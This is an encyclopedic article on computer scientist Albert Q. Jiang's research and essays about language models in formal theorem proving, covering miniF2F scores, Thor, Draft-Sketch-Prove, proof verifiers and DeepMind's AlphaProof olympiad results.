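# Albert Q. Jiang's public views on the pace of AI progress in formal theorem proving

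## Who Albert Jiang is and what his own experiments found, 2022 to 2024

Albert Qiaochu Jiang is a computer scientist who trains language models to write mathematics that a computer can check. He is Head of Formal Reasoning at Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and Ingeniøren's speaker biography, *Albert Qiaochu Jiang*, calls him a founding member of the company. He has commented only briefly on how fast AI is improving at formal proof, in two essays on his blog and in passing remarks in his research papers. The papers also report his own measurements of what language models could prove while he was forming his views.

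Jiang took a first degree in engineering at Cambridge and a master's in computer science at Oxford. By the third year of his doctorate he was working part-time at Mistral, according to his University of Cambridge profile. His thesis, *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation* (2024), is dated 25 August 2024. It draws on six papers, according to an announcement by Jiang that Omohundro (2024) reposted as *Jiang's PhD thesis*, and leaves out his work on Mistral's own models. By December 2024 he was at Mistral full-time, as Jiang (2024) wrote on his blog, *Thoughts*. A year earlier he had written there that he joined because he disliked having to choose, for his research, between open models that were not good enough and closed ones that he could only query from outside.

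### Machine-checked mathematics and the miniF2F benchmark

Most mathematics is written informally, in prose and symbols that leave out obvious steps. Formal mathematics spells everything out in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that accepts a proof only after checking every step. Even a simple textbook remark can leave out a necessary assumption. In *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023) give the example that the two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0, x₁ and x₂, sum to 3. The formal version must state that x₁ and x₂ differ, because otherwise both could equal 1 and the claim would be false.

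Autoformalization is the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a proof assistant's language. It would let computers check the huge informal literature, but in 2022 language models had little formal text to learn from. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave the size of the Archive of Formal Proofs, the main public library of Isabelle proofs, as 180 megabytes. That is less than 0.18% of the training data of Codex, the OpenAI model they used. Almost no texts gave the same statement in both informal and formal language.

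Jiang tested most of his systems on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 hand-formalised statements, half for validation and half for testing (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021, *MiniF2F*). Of the 488, 260 come from MATH, a collection of competition exercises in five grades of difficulty. Another 160 come from actual contests, including 40 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the remaining 68 are custom problems.

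The first scores were low. GPT-f, an OpenAI prover derived from GPT-3, proved 24.6% of the test problems in Lean with one attempt at each, and 29.2% with eight. The proofs it found averaged two or three steps. Much of this success came from Lean's proof commands, since a simple search through a fixed list of them, with no neural network, proved 18.0%. In Metamath, a proof assistant without such commands, GPT-f proved 1.3%.

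### Handing routine steps to automated provers

Jiang first responded to weak models by giving them less to do. A proof in a large library depends on choosing the right earlier theorems to cite, a task known as premise selection, and language models were bad at it. *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported that its model's steps advanced the proof 1.9% of the time when they cited earlier results, against 28.2% when they cited none.

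Isabelle's existing Sledgehammer tool takes the current goal, adds hundreds of possibly relevant facts, and passes everything to automated theorem provers, which search for proofs without human help. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer rebuilds the result as a step that Isabelle can check. Thor combines Sledgehammer with a language model. Before training, the researchers replaced the steps that Sledgehammer could supply with a single marker. The model learned to emit this marker where Sledgehammer was likely to succeed, and the system called Sledgehammer at those points. The model wrote all the other steps itself.

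The language model alone proved 39.0% of 3,000 theorems that the researchers had held back from the Archive, and Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7%. At least one of the two succeeded on 48.8%. Thor proved 57.0%, so roughly one theorem in twelve needed both.

The gain on miniF2F was smaller, from 24.2% for the language model to 29.9% for Thor. Jiang and colleagues presented this as a new record, just above the 29.6% of another group's Lean prover, which was trained by expert iteration, meaning repeated training on the model's own attempts that the checker accepted. The lead of 0.3 points amounts to less than one of the benchmark's 244 problems. They had a stronger case that Thor required less labour and computing. They estimated that expert iteration on the same scale would take 100 hours of human formalising and 500 hours on Google's AI chips, while Thor needed little beyond ordinary training.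 They also thought that other weaknesses of language models could be "identified and solved similarly", by borrowing tools from neighbouring fields.

### Translating problems into training data

Expert iteration needs a supply of formal problems, which people are slow to write. Zheng and colleagues estimated 15 minutes per statement. Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model could translate problems into formal statements instead. They gave Codex a few examples and checked 150 of its Isabelle translations by hand. Of these, 38 (25.3%) were perfect.

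In a separate case study, Codex correctly stated a 1987 IMO problem as a proof by contradiction. The problem asks for a proof that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987. Codex's failures came mostly from ordinary words that did not match Isabelle's definitions. For example, it made up an Isabelle term for "linear function", but got the problem right once the prompt included an example about a line.

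The group then had Codex translate 3,908 problems, of which 3,363 came out as legal Isabelle. Thor proved 782 of them. After training on those proofs it proved 1,011, and the researchers trained it again. Its miniF2F score rose from 29.9% to 34.0% and then to 35.2%. (The paper's abstract gives the rise as 29.6% to 35.2%, because it counts from the previous record and not from Thor's own starting point.)

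Training on these translations helped even though only about a quarter of the sample was perfect. Probably one reason is that a mistranslated problem can still be a true theorem, and a checked proof of any true theorem is sound training material. The second round, on the same pool of problems, added only 1.2 points.

This paper contains the boldest remark about the future in Jiang's early work. Wu and colleagues hoped that better versions of the method would create a feedback loop between translation and proof, with "the potential of reaching human level capabilities in both respects". They credited the idea to earlier work by Christian Szegedy, one of the co-authors, and did not say when this might happen. They also cautioned that translating whole theories, including definitions, would require new research ideas, since models of the time could process only a few thousand words at once.

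Codex did much better in the opposite direction, turning 29 of 38 formal statements into more or less correct English. Jiang and colleagues used that asymmetry to build their 2023 dataset, MMA. They paid about $3,500 to have GPT-4 translate 332,000 Isabelle and Lean theorems into English, then trained LLaMA-33B, an open model, to translate the English back into formal statements. Experts judged 16% of its Isabelle statements and 18% of its Lean statements usable with little or no correction. The model scored zero before this training, and models trained on just one of the languages reached 6 to 11%.

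These figures are lower than Codex's 25.3% of the year before, but they are not directly comparable, because half of the new problems were undergraduate exercises and the model was different. In the dataset, GPT-4's English sometimes lost or changed details. *Lean-ing on Quality* (2025) later reported better results on the undergraduate exercises with a dataset 1/150th the size, which suggests that the quality of the pairs mattered more than their number. Jiang and colleagues also wanted to improve one model by repeated translation in both directions, but GPT-4 was closed to outside training, so they left the idea to future open models "with great hope". A month later, Jiang gave the same complaint as his reason for joining Mistral.

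### From an informal proof to a formal one

Jiang, Welleck and colleagues extended the work on translation from statements to proofs in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (October 2022). In their method, a person or a language model first drafts an informal proof. Codex then turns the draft into a formal sketch, which states the main claims in Isabelle's language and leaves a gap where each justification belongs. Finally, automated provers try to fill the gaps, and the attempt succeeds only if they fill every one.

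The first problem of the 1959 IMO, for example, is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n, meaning that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the two numbers is 1. Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, drafted a proof using Euclid's algorithm. Subtracting 14n + 3 from 21n + 4 leaves 7n + 1, and subtracting 7n + 1 twice from 14n + 3 leaves 1. Any number that divides both of the original numbers must therefore divide 1. Codex turned the draft into a sketch of five claims, and the provers closed the gaps as follows.

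| Claim in the formal sketch | What filled the gap |
|---|---|
| 21n + 4 = 1·(14n + 3) + 7n + 1 | Isabelle's general simplifier |
| 14n + 3 = 2·(7n + 1) + 1 | The same simplifier |
| gcd(7n + 1, 1) = 1 | The same simplifier |
| gcd(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = 1 | An external solver, citing a dozen facts |
| The theorem as stated | A standard logic routine |

The fourth line contains the main inference. Minerva's draft gives it only half a sentence, and the dozen facts that justify it are the sort of detail that language models were bad at finding. The method failed on this problem when it started from a human proof. Jiang and colleagues suspected that people leave gaps too large for the provers to fill, and that some of a hundred varied drafts from a model would suit the provers better.

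The automated provers alone solved 20.9% of the miniF2F test set. They solved 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs and 38.9% with sketches based on drafts from the largest Minerva model, a difference of one problem. Removing the informal draft lowered the success rate by 5.3 percentage points, and removing the automated provers, so that Codex had to write complete proofs, lowered it by 9.0. A much larger Minerva model solved no more problems in total than a mid-sized one, so the group concluded that the bottleneck had moved from drafting to the two later stages.

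They also read 50 of the Minerva drafts that had led to a valid formal proof. Only 29 were correct, while 16 contained a clear error and 5 were nonsense. In most of the bad cases the provers had mostly not relied on the draft, and in the rest Codex had corrected or skipped the faulty step. The formal proofs were sound despite the flawed drafts, which illustrates the value of machine checking.

The group planned to develop stronger provers and sketches that took fewer resources to produce. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) rebuilt the method with newer models and found it as powerful as the leading provers, so the 2022 scores seem to have been limited more by that year's models than by the method's design.

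### The thesis's verdict on language models

These systems are all built on the assumption that language models are good at some parts of mathematics and bad at others. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*. They asked people ranging from undergraduates to professors to work on undergraduate theorems with three OpenAI models, and to rate each answer without knowing which model had produced it. Ratings of correctness and helpfulness were closely correlated (0.83). Some participants who doubted that they could solve a problem themselves gave full marks to a wrong proof.

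Three mathematicians then questioned GPT-4 at length. William Hart asked it to show that 3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))). GPT-4 kept treating the expressions under the different roots as the same, and it still made elementary mistakes after a hint to peel off one root at a time. Hart concluded that the obstacle was often "high school algebra rather than the depth of the mathematics". Timothy Gowers found that when GPT-4 had to construct an example, it tended to give one first and justify it afterwards, often with obvious flaws. Wenda Li, one of Jiang's two supervisors, was more favourable. GPT-4 could identify which values of a variable broke a probability proof, and Li thought this went beyond memorisation.

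In his thesis, Jiang concludes from these findings that language models are strong in memory and in handling flexible input and output, but weak in complex reasoning and algebraic manipulation. The abstract presents Thor as a design that follows from this conclusion, but Thor came out a year before the study, so the study supported a division of labour that Jiang had already adopted. When an examiner asked at his thesis examination whether formal mathematics might prove futile, Jiang defended it. Collins and colleagues warned readers not to treat their findings as a firm judgment of what the models could become.

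### The scores as evidence of pace

All of these numbers are now history. Side by side, the miniF2F test scores look like a steady climb.

| System | Date | Proof assistant | Effort per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | September 2021 | Lean | One search | 24.6% |
| GPT-f | September 2021 | Lean | Eight searches | 29.2% |
| Thor | May 2022 | Isabelle | One search | 29.9% |
| Thor, trained on translated problems | May 2022 | Isabelle | One search | 35.2% |
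| Draft, Sketch, and Prove, human drafts | October 2022 | Isabelle | 100 sketches | 39.3% |

That gain of nearly 15 points in 13 months is a poor measure of the pace of progress. GPT-f gained almost 5 points from making eight attempts instead of one, with no change in the model. Draft, Sketch, and Prove made 100 attempts and used far larger models than Thor, which had 700 million parameters. The change of proof assistant also makes scores harder to compare. A Lean system of the same year had reached 41.0%, which Jiang and colleagues set aside as not directly comparable. The most reliable numbers in these papers come from experiments that changed a single ingredient, such as removing the automated provers, which lowered the score by 9 points. These results are evidence about methods and provide little information about how fast the field was progressing.

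The choice of problems also limits what a miniF2F score can show. The benchmark has little geometry or combinatorics, and its problems generally need no new definitions. Where a contest asks for all the numbers with some property, the formal version usually supplies the answer and asks only for a proof, which Zheng and colleagues admitted is sometimes much easier. A high score therefore shows skill at short, self-contained proofs, but not whether a system could find the answer unaided or build a theory over hundreds of pages. *MathlibLemma* (2026) adds that such tests reward depth on hard problems but do not measure breadth of mathematical knowledge.

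The statements also contained mistakes. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found that the formal and informal versions did not match in more than half of the problems. Correcting the benchmark raised the best score from 40% to 70% for systems that had to translate a problem before proving it.

A fixed set of problems can show when AI systems become able to do a given kind of mathematics. Jiang's best system solved 96 of the 244 test problems in October 2022, and *MechMath* (2026) solved 242.

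## What he argued in his essays of December 2023 and December 2024

Jiang described his expectations for the field in two posts on his blog, *Thoughts*. The first, from 18 December 2023, just after the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, mostly lists research directions he found promising. He wrote the second on 10 December 2024, soon after defending his thesis, to explain a change in his work. He wanted AI to reach "mathematical superintelligence", a term he left undefined, and expected formal tools to be crucial, but he now spent his working hours at Mistral on informal reasoning.

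### The 2023 essay: unreliable verifiers and costly search

At the conference, Jiang helped present a tutorial on machine learning for theorem proving. Ten days earlier, Azerbayev (2023) had used the forum thread *ML for Theorem Proving Tutorial* to invite Lean users to send in questions. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that ChatGPT, then a year old, had changed nothing in mathematics beyond school level, and asked when it would. Jiang gave no date in his reply, but asked who had promised such a change. He remembered excitement about language models for mathematics, but nothing about ChatGPT in particular. Buzzard later raised a forecast by Christian Szegedy, Jiang's co-author, that by 2029 machines would formalise 100 textbooks and solve ten interesting open conjectures. Wenda Li, Jiang's supervisor, thought that definitions were the hardest part of mathematics and could not imagine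 a model matching a professional at them in the near future.

His essay is similarly reserved about timing. He thought many people were entering the field for two seemingly conflicting reasons. AI had become good enough to hint at what it might do for mathematics, but it still reasoned so badly that mathematics was an obvious thing to work on. Language models could help people search a formal library, for instance, but even the best "can't reliably verify abstract reasoning steps", including very simple ones.

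He therefore wanted someone to train a verifier that could judge whether a proof is right, and that worked beyond simple arithmetic. Proof assistants already do this for formal proofs. Jiang valued their verdicts because they are guaranteed, but found them conservative and inflexible. The alternative was fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further, in this case on examples of good and bad reasoning. After the conference, he was less confident that this would work. Popular models had learned by imitating the internet, and he thought fine-tuning could add knowledge or change a model's style more easily than it could teach a complicated new skill. He applied this doubt only to the models that existed in 2023, and he urged researchers to try both approaches.

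Jiang's most concrete expectation in the essay concerns the resources needed for proof search. He recalled that HyperTree Proof Search, a leading system of 2022, had needed 400 GPUs for two weeks, a separate cluster of ordinary processors and a stellar team. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) reports that the system used 232 GPUs for Lean and 384 older ones for Metamath. One language model proposes steps, each of which may split a goal into several subgoals. A second model estimates the chance of proving each subgoal, and the system multiplies these estimates to score the goal they came from. It then trains both models on the results of its searches. Its best Lean version solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems after 1,360 GPU-days of training.

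By December 2023 there were better pretrained models, better ways of compressing them and a much faster version of Lean. Jiang concluded that researchers should be able to build something similar that ran on an M1, Apple's laptop chip, or even without a graphics processor.

The computing required did fall, though more slowly than he seems to have hoped. Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt this kind of search from scratch in *NanoProof* and solved 50.8% of the test problems with roughly 90 times less computing than HyperTree Proof Search. They trained the system on one eight-GPU machine, with two more machines running Lean. Earlier systems of this type had no public data or working code, which kept open researchers from using the method until late 2026. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) reached 79.9% in *REAP* with a small model and 60 GPU-days of reinforcement learning, not counting the computing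 used to pretrain the model.

Neither result came from a laptop. Wang and colleagues tested their system on 32 data-centre GPUs for about three hours, allowing 32 searches for each of 244 problems. That is around 45 seconds of GPU time per search, so a patient user could probably run a single search on a good laptop, though training such a system on one would be much harder.

### The 2024 essay: why a believer in formal mathematics left it

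Jiang builds the second essay on a passage he quotes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who divides mathematical education into three stages. Students begin with intuition and examples, learning calculus, for instance, through slopes and areas. They then learn to prove everything properly. Experts finally return to intuition, because they can make a loose argument rigorous whenever they need to. The examiner who had asked Jiang whether formal mathematics might be futile reasoned that human mathematics ends in this "post-rigorous" stage.

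Jiang asked both examiners where the best AI stood. They placed it between the intuitive and the rigorous stage. He replied that, in that case, formal mathematics was "the necessary path to post-rigorous artificial intelligence". In the essay, he wrote that this answer had a serious flaw because it assumes machines must learn mathematics in the same order as people.

The examiners' placement is now out of date. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao said in a 2026 talk that AI is pretty good at producing and checking proofs, and that the difficulty lies in the next step, where people must evaluate and explain them. His assessment doesn't settle whether AI needed formal mathematics to reach that level.

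After rejecting the analogy, Jiang compared how people and machines learn. He started with the training signal, the feedback a learner gets on how well it is doing. A good signal is accurate, informative and diverse, and he suggested as a rough formula that intelligence grows with the quantity of data (or perhaps its logarithm) times the quality of the signal. A human teacher can point to the faulty step, offer a hint or identify a technique that will work on other problems, whereas a language model's training has to reduce all of that to a single number.

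Another difficulty is that these models produce text in one direction, one piece at a time, so a model can abandon an idea only by adding more text after it. Jiang compared a language model to a NAND gate, a simple electronic component from which engineers can build any logic circuit. Building circuits this way is laborious, since even the common XOR gate takes four NANDs.

He thought people had one clear advantage over models, credit assignment, which means identifying the parts of a solution that made it succeed or fail. People mostly do this in conversation and rarely write it down, which might explain why models had not learned it. The models' advantage was scale. A model can read every mathematics paper in a short time, although Jiang added that understanding them is different. Developers can also run it on any number of devices, whereas human knowledge passes slowly from one mind to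 another.

Scale provides quantity, but Jiang thought quality and diversity were in shorter supply. He knew of no large group of individually stupid people that had achieved anything significant in mathematics, and he saw no reason to expect it of machines. He wrote that developers might at some point have to build a formal system with translation to and from ordinary language. This would take a large but fixed amount of effort, while the computing power needed without such a system could grow explosively.

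He gave no estimate of either cost, and "constant" is questionable because new mathematics keeps bringing new definitions, which Li had called the hardest part to formalise. People would therefore have to keep extending a translation system unless it learned to write good definitions itself.

Jiang's move to informal work is poor evidence that he changed his mind about formal methods. He expected the leading developers to ignore these methods until they became the easiest way to make progress. He thought that mathematics needed the best available models in any case, and that informal training was still producing large gains. Researchers who worked on formal mathematics without such models risked seeing a new general model make their work obsolete, as BERT and GPT-3 had done to older language research and OpenAI's o1 to much work on reasoning. He decided to push the informal route as hard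 as he could, hoping that everyone would see sooner that formal tools were necessary.

### Is checking a proof easier than finding one?

The essay's sharpest criticism is of the generator-verifier gap, which Jiang called a myth. The idea is that checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a model can produce many attempts, a verifier can discard the bad ones, and the rest form better training data than the model started with. Repeating this cycle is called expert iteration, which Jiang had used to train Thor. He did not know where the idea of the gap had started. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, and to the distinction in computer science between finding and checking solutions.

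Jiang had two objections. First, he argued that the theory exaggerates how hard it is to find proofs. If the search really grew combinatorially, people would not so often find proofs hundreds of pages long, so human mathematicians must work on a special class of problems that they handle efficiently. Second, he argued that AI training data contains far less checking than proving, so for a machine, verification might be "as hard as, or even harder than" generation.

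The first objection is weaker because, even if finding proofs is easier than the worst case, checking them could still be much easier than finding them. To test the second, suppose that a model attempts 1,000 proofs and 50 are correct. A proof assistant would reject all 950 wrong proofs. A trained verifier that accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones would keep 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the new training data would be wrong.

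Real verifiers can do worse. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and compared the models' verdicts with the experts'. They also fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert judgments and 1,200 repaired proofs, and counted a proof as accepted only if the model approved it all eight times. The table applies the rates they measured on 94 held-out proofs to the same imaginary 1,000 attempts.

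| Filter | Correct proofs kept | Wrong proofs kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Imaginary verifier (90% and 10%) | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 32 | 190 | 14% |
| Kong and colleagues' verifier | 40 | 143 | 22% |
| Proof assistant | 50 | 0 | 100% |

Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge, so these rates probably understate how well the models would do on an ordinary batch. The last row overstates how well the proof assistant would do, because it assumes the model can write all 50 correct proofs in formal language.

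When a verifier accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is correct are multiplied by the rate at which the verifier accepts correct proofs divided by the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. For the imaginary verifier that ratio is 9. If 5% of attempts are correct, about 32% of the accepted proofs are correct, and if half the attempts are correct, 90% of the accepted proofs are. An imperfect verifier is therefore adequate for problems that a model already solves often, but it is least reliable on the hard problems that the model has most to learn from.

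Checking a proof repeatedly helps less than one might hope, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Kong and colleagues' verifier accepted 23% of wrong proofs in a single pass. It accepted 15% in all eight passes, when almost none would have got through if its errors had been independent.

The example supports Jiang's objection about trained verifiers but not a general suspicion of the gap, because with a proof assistant the gap is real and expert iteration can exploit it. HyperTree Proof Search shows this in a simple formal system for proving identities between expressions. Its model eventually proved 91.3% of a set of identities when it learned from its own checked searches, but never more than 36% without this training, even after a similar number of attempts.

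Defenders of informal methods can reply that a proof assistant guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not say what the mathematician meant. According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a valid proof of a wrong statement does more harm than having no proof, though a person can check a translation much more easily than a long argument. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) used Lean to check the proofs and had a person check that the assumptions and conclusion matched the original problem. They found that formalisation took much longer than they had expected. The objection matters most when someone wants a particular theorem proved, and less for training data, as Thor's gains from imperfect translations suggest.

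Later research on informal proofs partly supports Jiang's view. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported that progress was held back by the lack of a gap between models' ability to check natural-language proofs and their ability to write them, and that models often approved plainly flawed proofs. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), by contrast, three models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. That is a low bar, since a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures. Kong and colleagues found that, across 11 models, skill at proving barely predicted overall skill at checking (a rank correlation of 0.21) but did correlate with skill at rejecting bad proofs (0.78). Checking looks like a partly separate ability, as Jiang's argument about training data would suggest.

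His 2023 doubt about fine-tuning has held up less well. Shao and colleagues paid experts to score proofs and rewarded a language model for matching the scores. A second trained model checked whether the faults the first model reported were real. They used the resulting verifier to train a proof writer, whose new proofs supplied harder cases for the verifier. The last two rounds of this process needed no human labels. Using a large amount of computation, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. This verifier and the one from Kong and colleagues both started from pretrained language models much newer than the ones Jiang had in mind. His narrow claim may therefore have been right for 2023, but it was a poor guide to later progress.

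### *Reasoning Arena*: a judge for when right and wrong are not enough

Jiang returned to the question of training signals in *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper written largely at Mistral on which he was the last of five authors. The paper starts from a weakness in a common form of reinforcement learning. A model makes eight attempts at a problem, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

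The group kept the exact marking when it distinguished between the attempts. Otherwise, they asked a larger language model to compare the attempts' reasoning in pairs. To save time, they compared each new attempt with at most three others: the best, the worst and the middle one so far. They then used a standard statistical model to assign each attempt a strength β, where attempt i beats attempt j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)). These strengths served as the rewards.

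An 8-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way averaged 53.9 on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, against 46.3 with exact marking alone. It needed about half as many attempts per training step, because the system no longer discarded uninformative groups. Using pairwise comparisons for every group, even where exact marking would have worked, lowered the average to 51.6. This result fits Jiang's earlier preference for guaranteed signals where they exist.

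The main judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, so Jiang had now co-authored work that relied on the kind of fine-tuned verifier he had doubted in 2023. But its task was easier than the one he described then, because it was given the correct final answer and the problems did not require formal proofs. It also had 685 billion parameters, so part of the gain may come from using a large model to train a small one.

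The method's rankings could be crude. On one problem whose answer was 27, it ranked an attempt that extrapolated from small cases to 20 above an unsupported guess of 41, partly because 20 was closer. The method also doesn't solve credit assignment as Jiang had described it, because it ranks whole attempts and then rewards every part of an attempt equally, including any faulty step.

### His testable expectations

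The two essays contain six expectations that later events could count for or against.

| Expectation | Essay | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search of 2022 quality should run on a laptop | 2023 | An open system that matches the 2022 scores on one |
| Fine-tuning existing language models may well not produce a good verifier | 2023 | A fine-tuned verifier that agrees closely with experts |
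| For AI, checking a proof may be as hard as finding one | 2024 | Models' results at both tasks on the same problems |
| Leading developers will adopt formal methods only once these are the easiest path | 2024 | When they adopt them, and their reasons |
| Informal training may run short of good signals, forcing a turn to formal systems | 2024 | Whether progress stalls without proof assistants |
| Informal mathematics alone will not produce mathematical superintelligence | 2024 | A system that gets there without formal tools |

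Neither essay attaches a date or a probability to any of these claims. The laptop claim would be the easiest to settle. The claim about leading developers is the hardest to refute, because whenever a company adopts formal methods, someone can say afterwards that they had become the easiest path.

Jiang also expected that mathematical superintelligence would require formality, but said he would "very happily" accept that he had been wrong if he found that informal mathematics alone could bring it about. He did not define superintelligence, so an informal system could win every mathematics competition without clearly meeting that condition.

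## Olympiad results of 2024 and 2025 as a test of his views

The IMO sets six new problems every July, so AI systems cannot have been trained on them beforehand. The 2024 contest took place five months before Jiang's second essay, and the 2025 contest took place seven months after it. The 2024 results were already public when he wrote the essay, so only the 2025 results can test his predictions.

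### AlphaGeometry, January 2024

Google DeepMind's first olympiad system, AlphaGeometry, handled only geometry. It solved 25 of 30 problems from past contests, while the best earlier program, which used a 1978 method by Wen-Tsün Wu, solved ten. Jiang does not appear to have commented on it in writing, although one of its five authors, Yuhuai Wu, had worked with him on autoformalization in 2022.

Many olympiad geometry proofs depend on a point or line that the problem does not mention. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine applies fixed rules to derive every fact it can from the diagram. If that does not reach the conclusion, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram and the engine runs again. To train the model, the developers ran the engine on hundreds of millions of random diagrams. They worked backwards from each derived fact to find the points that its proof needed but its statement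 left out. This gave them 100 million artificial proofs, so they needed no human ones.

Thor had divided the work similarly, with a language model choosing the direction and automated provers doing the exact reasoning. AlphaGeometry's success therefore fits what Jiang concluded in his thesis about the strengths and weaknesses of language models, though he did not draw the connection himself.

AlphaGeometry is weaker evidence for proof assistants because it used its own language of geometric relations, not Lean. Van Doorn (2024) announced the system to Lean users in *AlphaGeometry*, and in the discussion that followed, the mathematician Heather Macbeth put its score at roughly 21 out of 32. Two of DeepMind's translations dropped one direction of an "if and only if". Another gave the solver an object that contestants had to find, and in a fourth case the system proved only one of two parts.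 Macbeth also listed five problems that DeepMind seemed to have left out without good reason.

Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 IMO problems, found another gap in AlphaGeometry. A 2002 problem asks for a proof that a certain point is the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. Because its language had no inequalities, AlphaGeometry could not use the condition that rules out the centres of three other circles, which lie outside the triangle and touch the lines of its sides. A contestant who ignored that condition would have scored at most six points out of seven.

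### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

AlphaProof works in Lean and is much closer to Jiang's own research. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the developers fine-tuned Gemini, the company's general language model, to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. Nature Asia reports 80 million formal statements.

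Jason Rute, a researcher in the field, explained the difference between the two numbers in a forum discussion that Wieser opened (*IMO results from Google DeepMind*, 2024). AlphaProof translated each problem in many ways, and it could use even the false translations because disproving them gave it useful practice. Jiang and his co-authors had seen in 2022 that imperfect translations could improve a prover, but they had only 3,363 usable ones, while AlphaProof had about 24,000 times as many.

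The training method came from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof treats the statements still to be proved as the board position and a Lean proof command as a move. Lean checks each proof or disproof that the search finds, and the system trains on the successes before it attempts harder problems. Rute was struck by how standard this was. He thought the newer ideas were all in the use of language models to translate problems, propose answers and generate variants.

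Proposing answers matters because many olympiad problems ask for an unknown quantity as well as a proof. The first problem of 2024 asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. If α = 2k for an integer k, the sum is kn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. A wrong guess such as "all integers" fails quickly, since α = 1 and n = 2 give a sum of 3, which is not a multiple of 2. It is harder to prove that only the even integers work.

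When its search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof generated variations of it, tried to prove or disprove them, and trained on the results until it could solve the original. This method suggests that a proof assistant can help with both the quality and the diversity that Jiang found scarce in training signals. Lean guarantees that proofs are correct, and a language model can supply many related problems, although AlphaProof's variations were still based on problems that people had already posed.

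### The silver-medal result of 2024

AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won. According to the technical paper that Lean users discussed in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), Gemini found the right answer to all four problems that required one.

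| Problem | Field | Answer to find first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Yes, found | AlphaProof proved it |
| 2 | Number theory | Yes, found | AlphaProof proved it |
| 3 | Combinatorics | No | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | No | AlphaGeometry 2 proved it in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Yes, found | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | Yes, found | AlphaProof proved it |

Only five contestants solved problem 6. Contestants had nine hours for the whole exam, while AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand. DeepMind had used automatic translation to produce millions of practice problems but did not rely on it in the contest, where a mistranslation could have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong theorem.

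Both failures were in combinatorics, where proofs that are short in ordinary language can be very long in Lean. Myers later wrote formal solutions to both problems. His proof for problem 5 was longer than any other in the two main Lean collections of olympiad solutions, and his proof for problem 3 was longer still. This supports Jiang's 2023 complaint that formal signals are reliable but inflexible.

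AlphaProof's proofs were also strange. Its solution to problem 2 begins with a proof by induction on the number 12, in which the first case contains all of the substantive argument and the remaining case is trivial. Lean accepts this because every step is valid. Its check is perfectly accurate but doesn't measure whether a proof is clear or well chosen, so it meets only part of Jiang's later description of a good training signal.

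The result is also some evidence against one of his predictions. In December 2024 he expected leading developers to avoid formal methods until they became the easiest way forward, but DeepMind had already built the world's strongest olympiad system around Lean. In his defence, AlphaProof was a specialised system, separate from the company's general models, and Google DeepMind was also testing a natural-language system on the same six problems, with results it called very promising.

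### Jiang's comment on AlphaProof

Jiang responded to AlphaProof in a single forum post on 9 August 2024. (Andy Jiang, who wrote many posts in the same thread, is a different person.) A newcomer had asked whether anyone was building an open copy of the system. Rute replied that it depended on the purpose, since a program that needed three days and a lot of hardware would not necessarily help ordinary Lean users.

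Jiang agreed, writing that current AI was "ripe enough to provide normal users of Lean a good productivity boost" if developers built the tools properly. He wanted people to replicate AlphaProof and make it smaller, more efficient and easier to use, much as he had hoped in 2023 to see older proof search running on a laptop. He also wanted to close the gap between research and applications. In the post, he gave no opinion on the medal and did not predict what would come next. The post implies that by mid-2024 he thought engineering limited practical tools more than the models' ability did.

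Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, answered that very few research demonstrations had become usable tools. Academics get little credit for the engineering needed to turn demonstrations into tools, and Morrison guessed that the large companies were going straight to general code generation.

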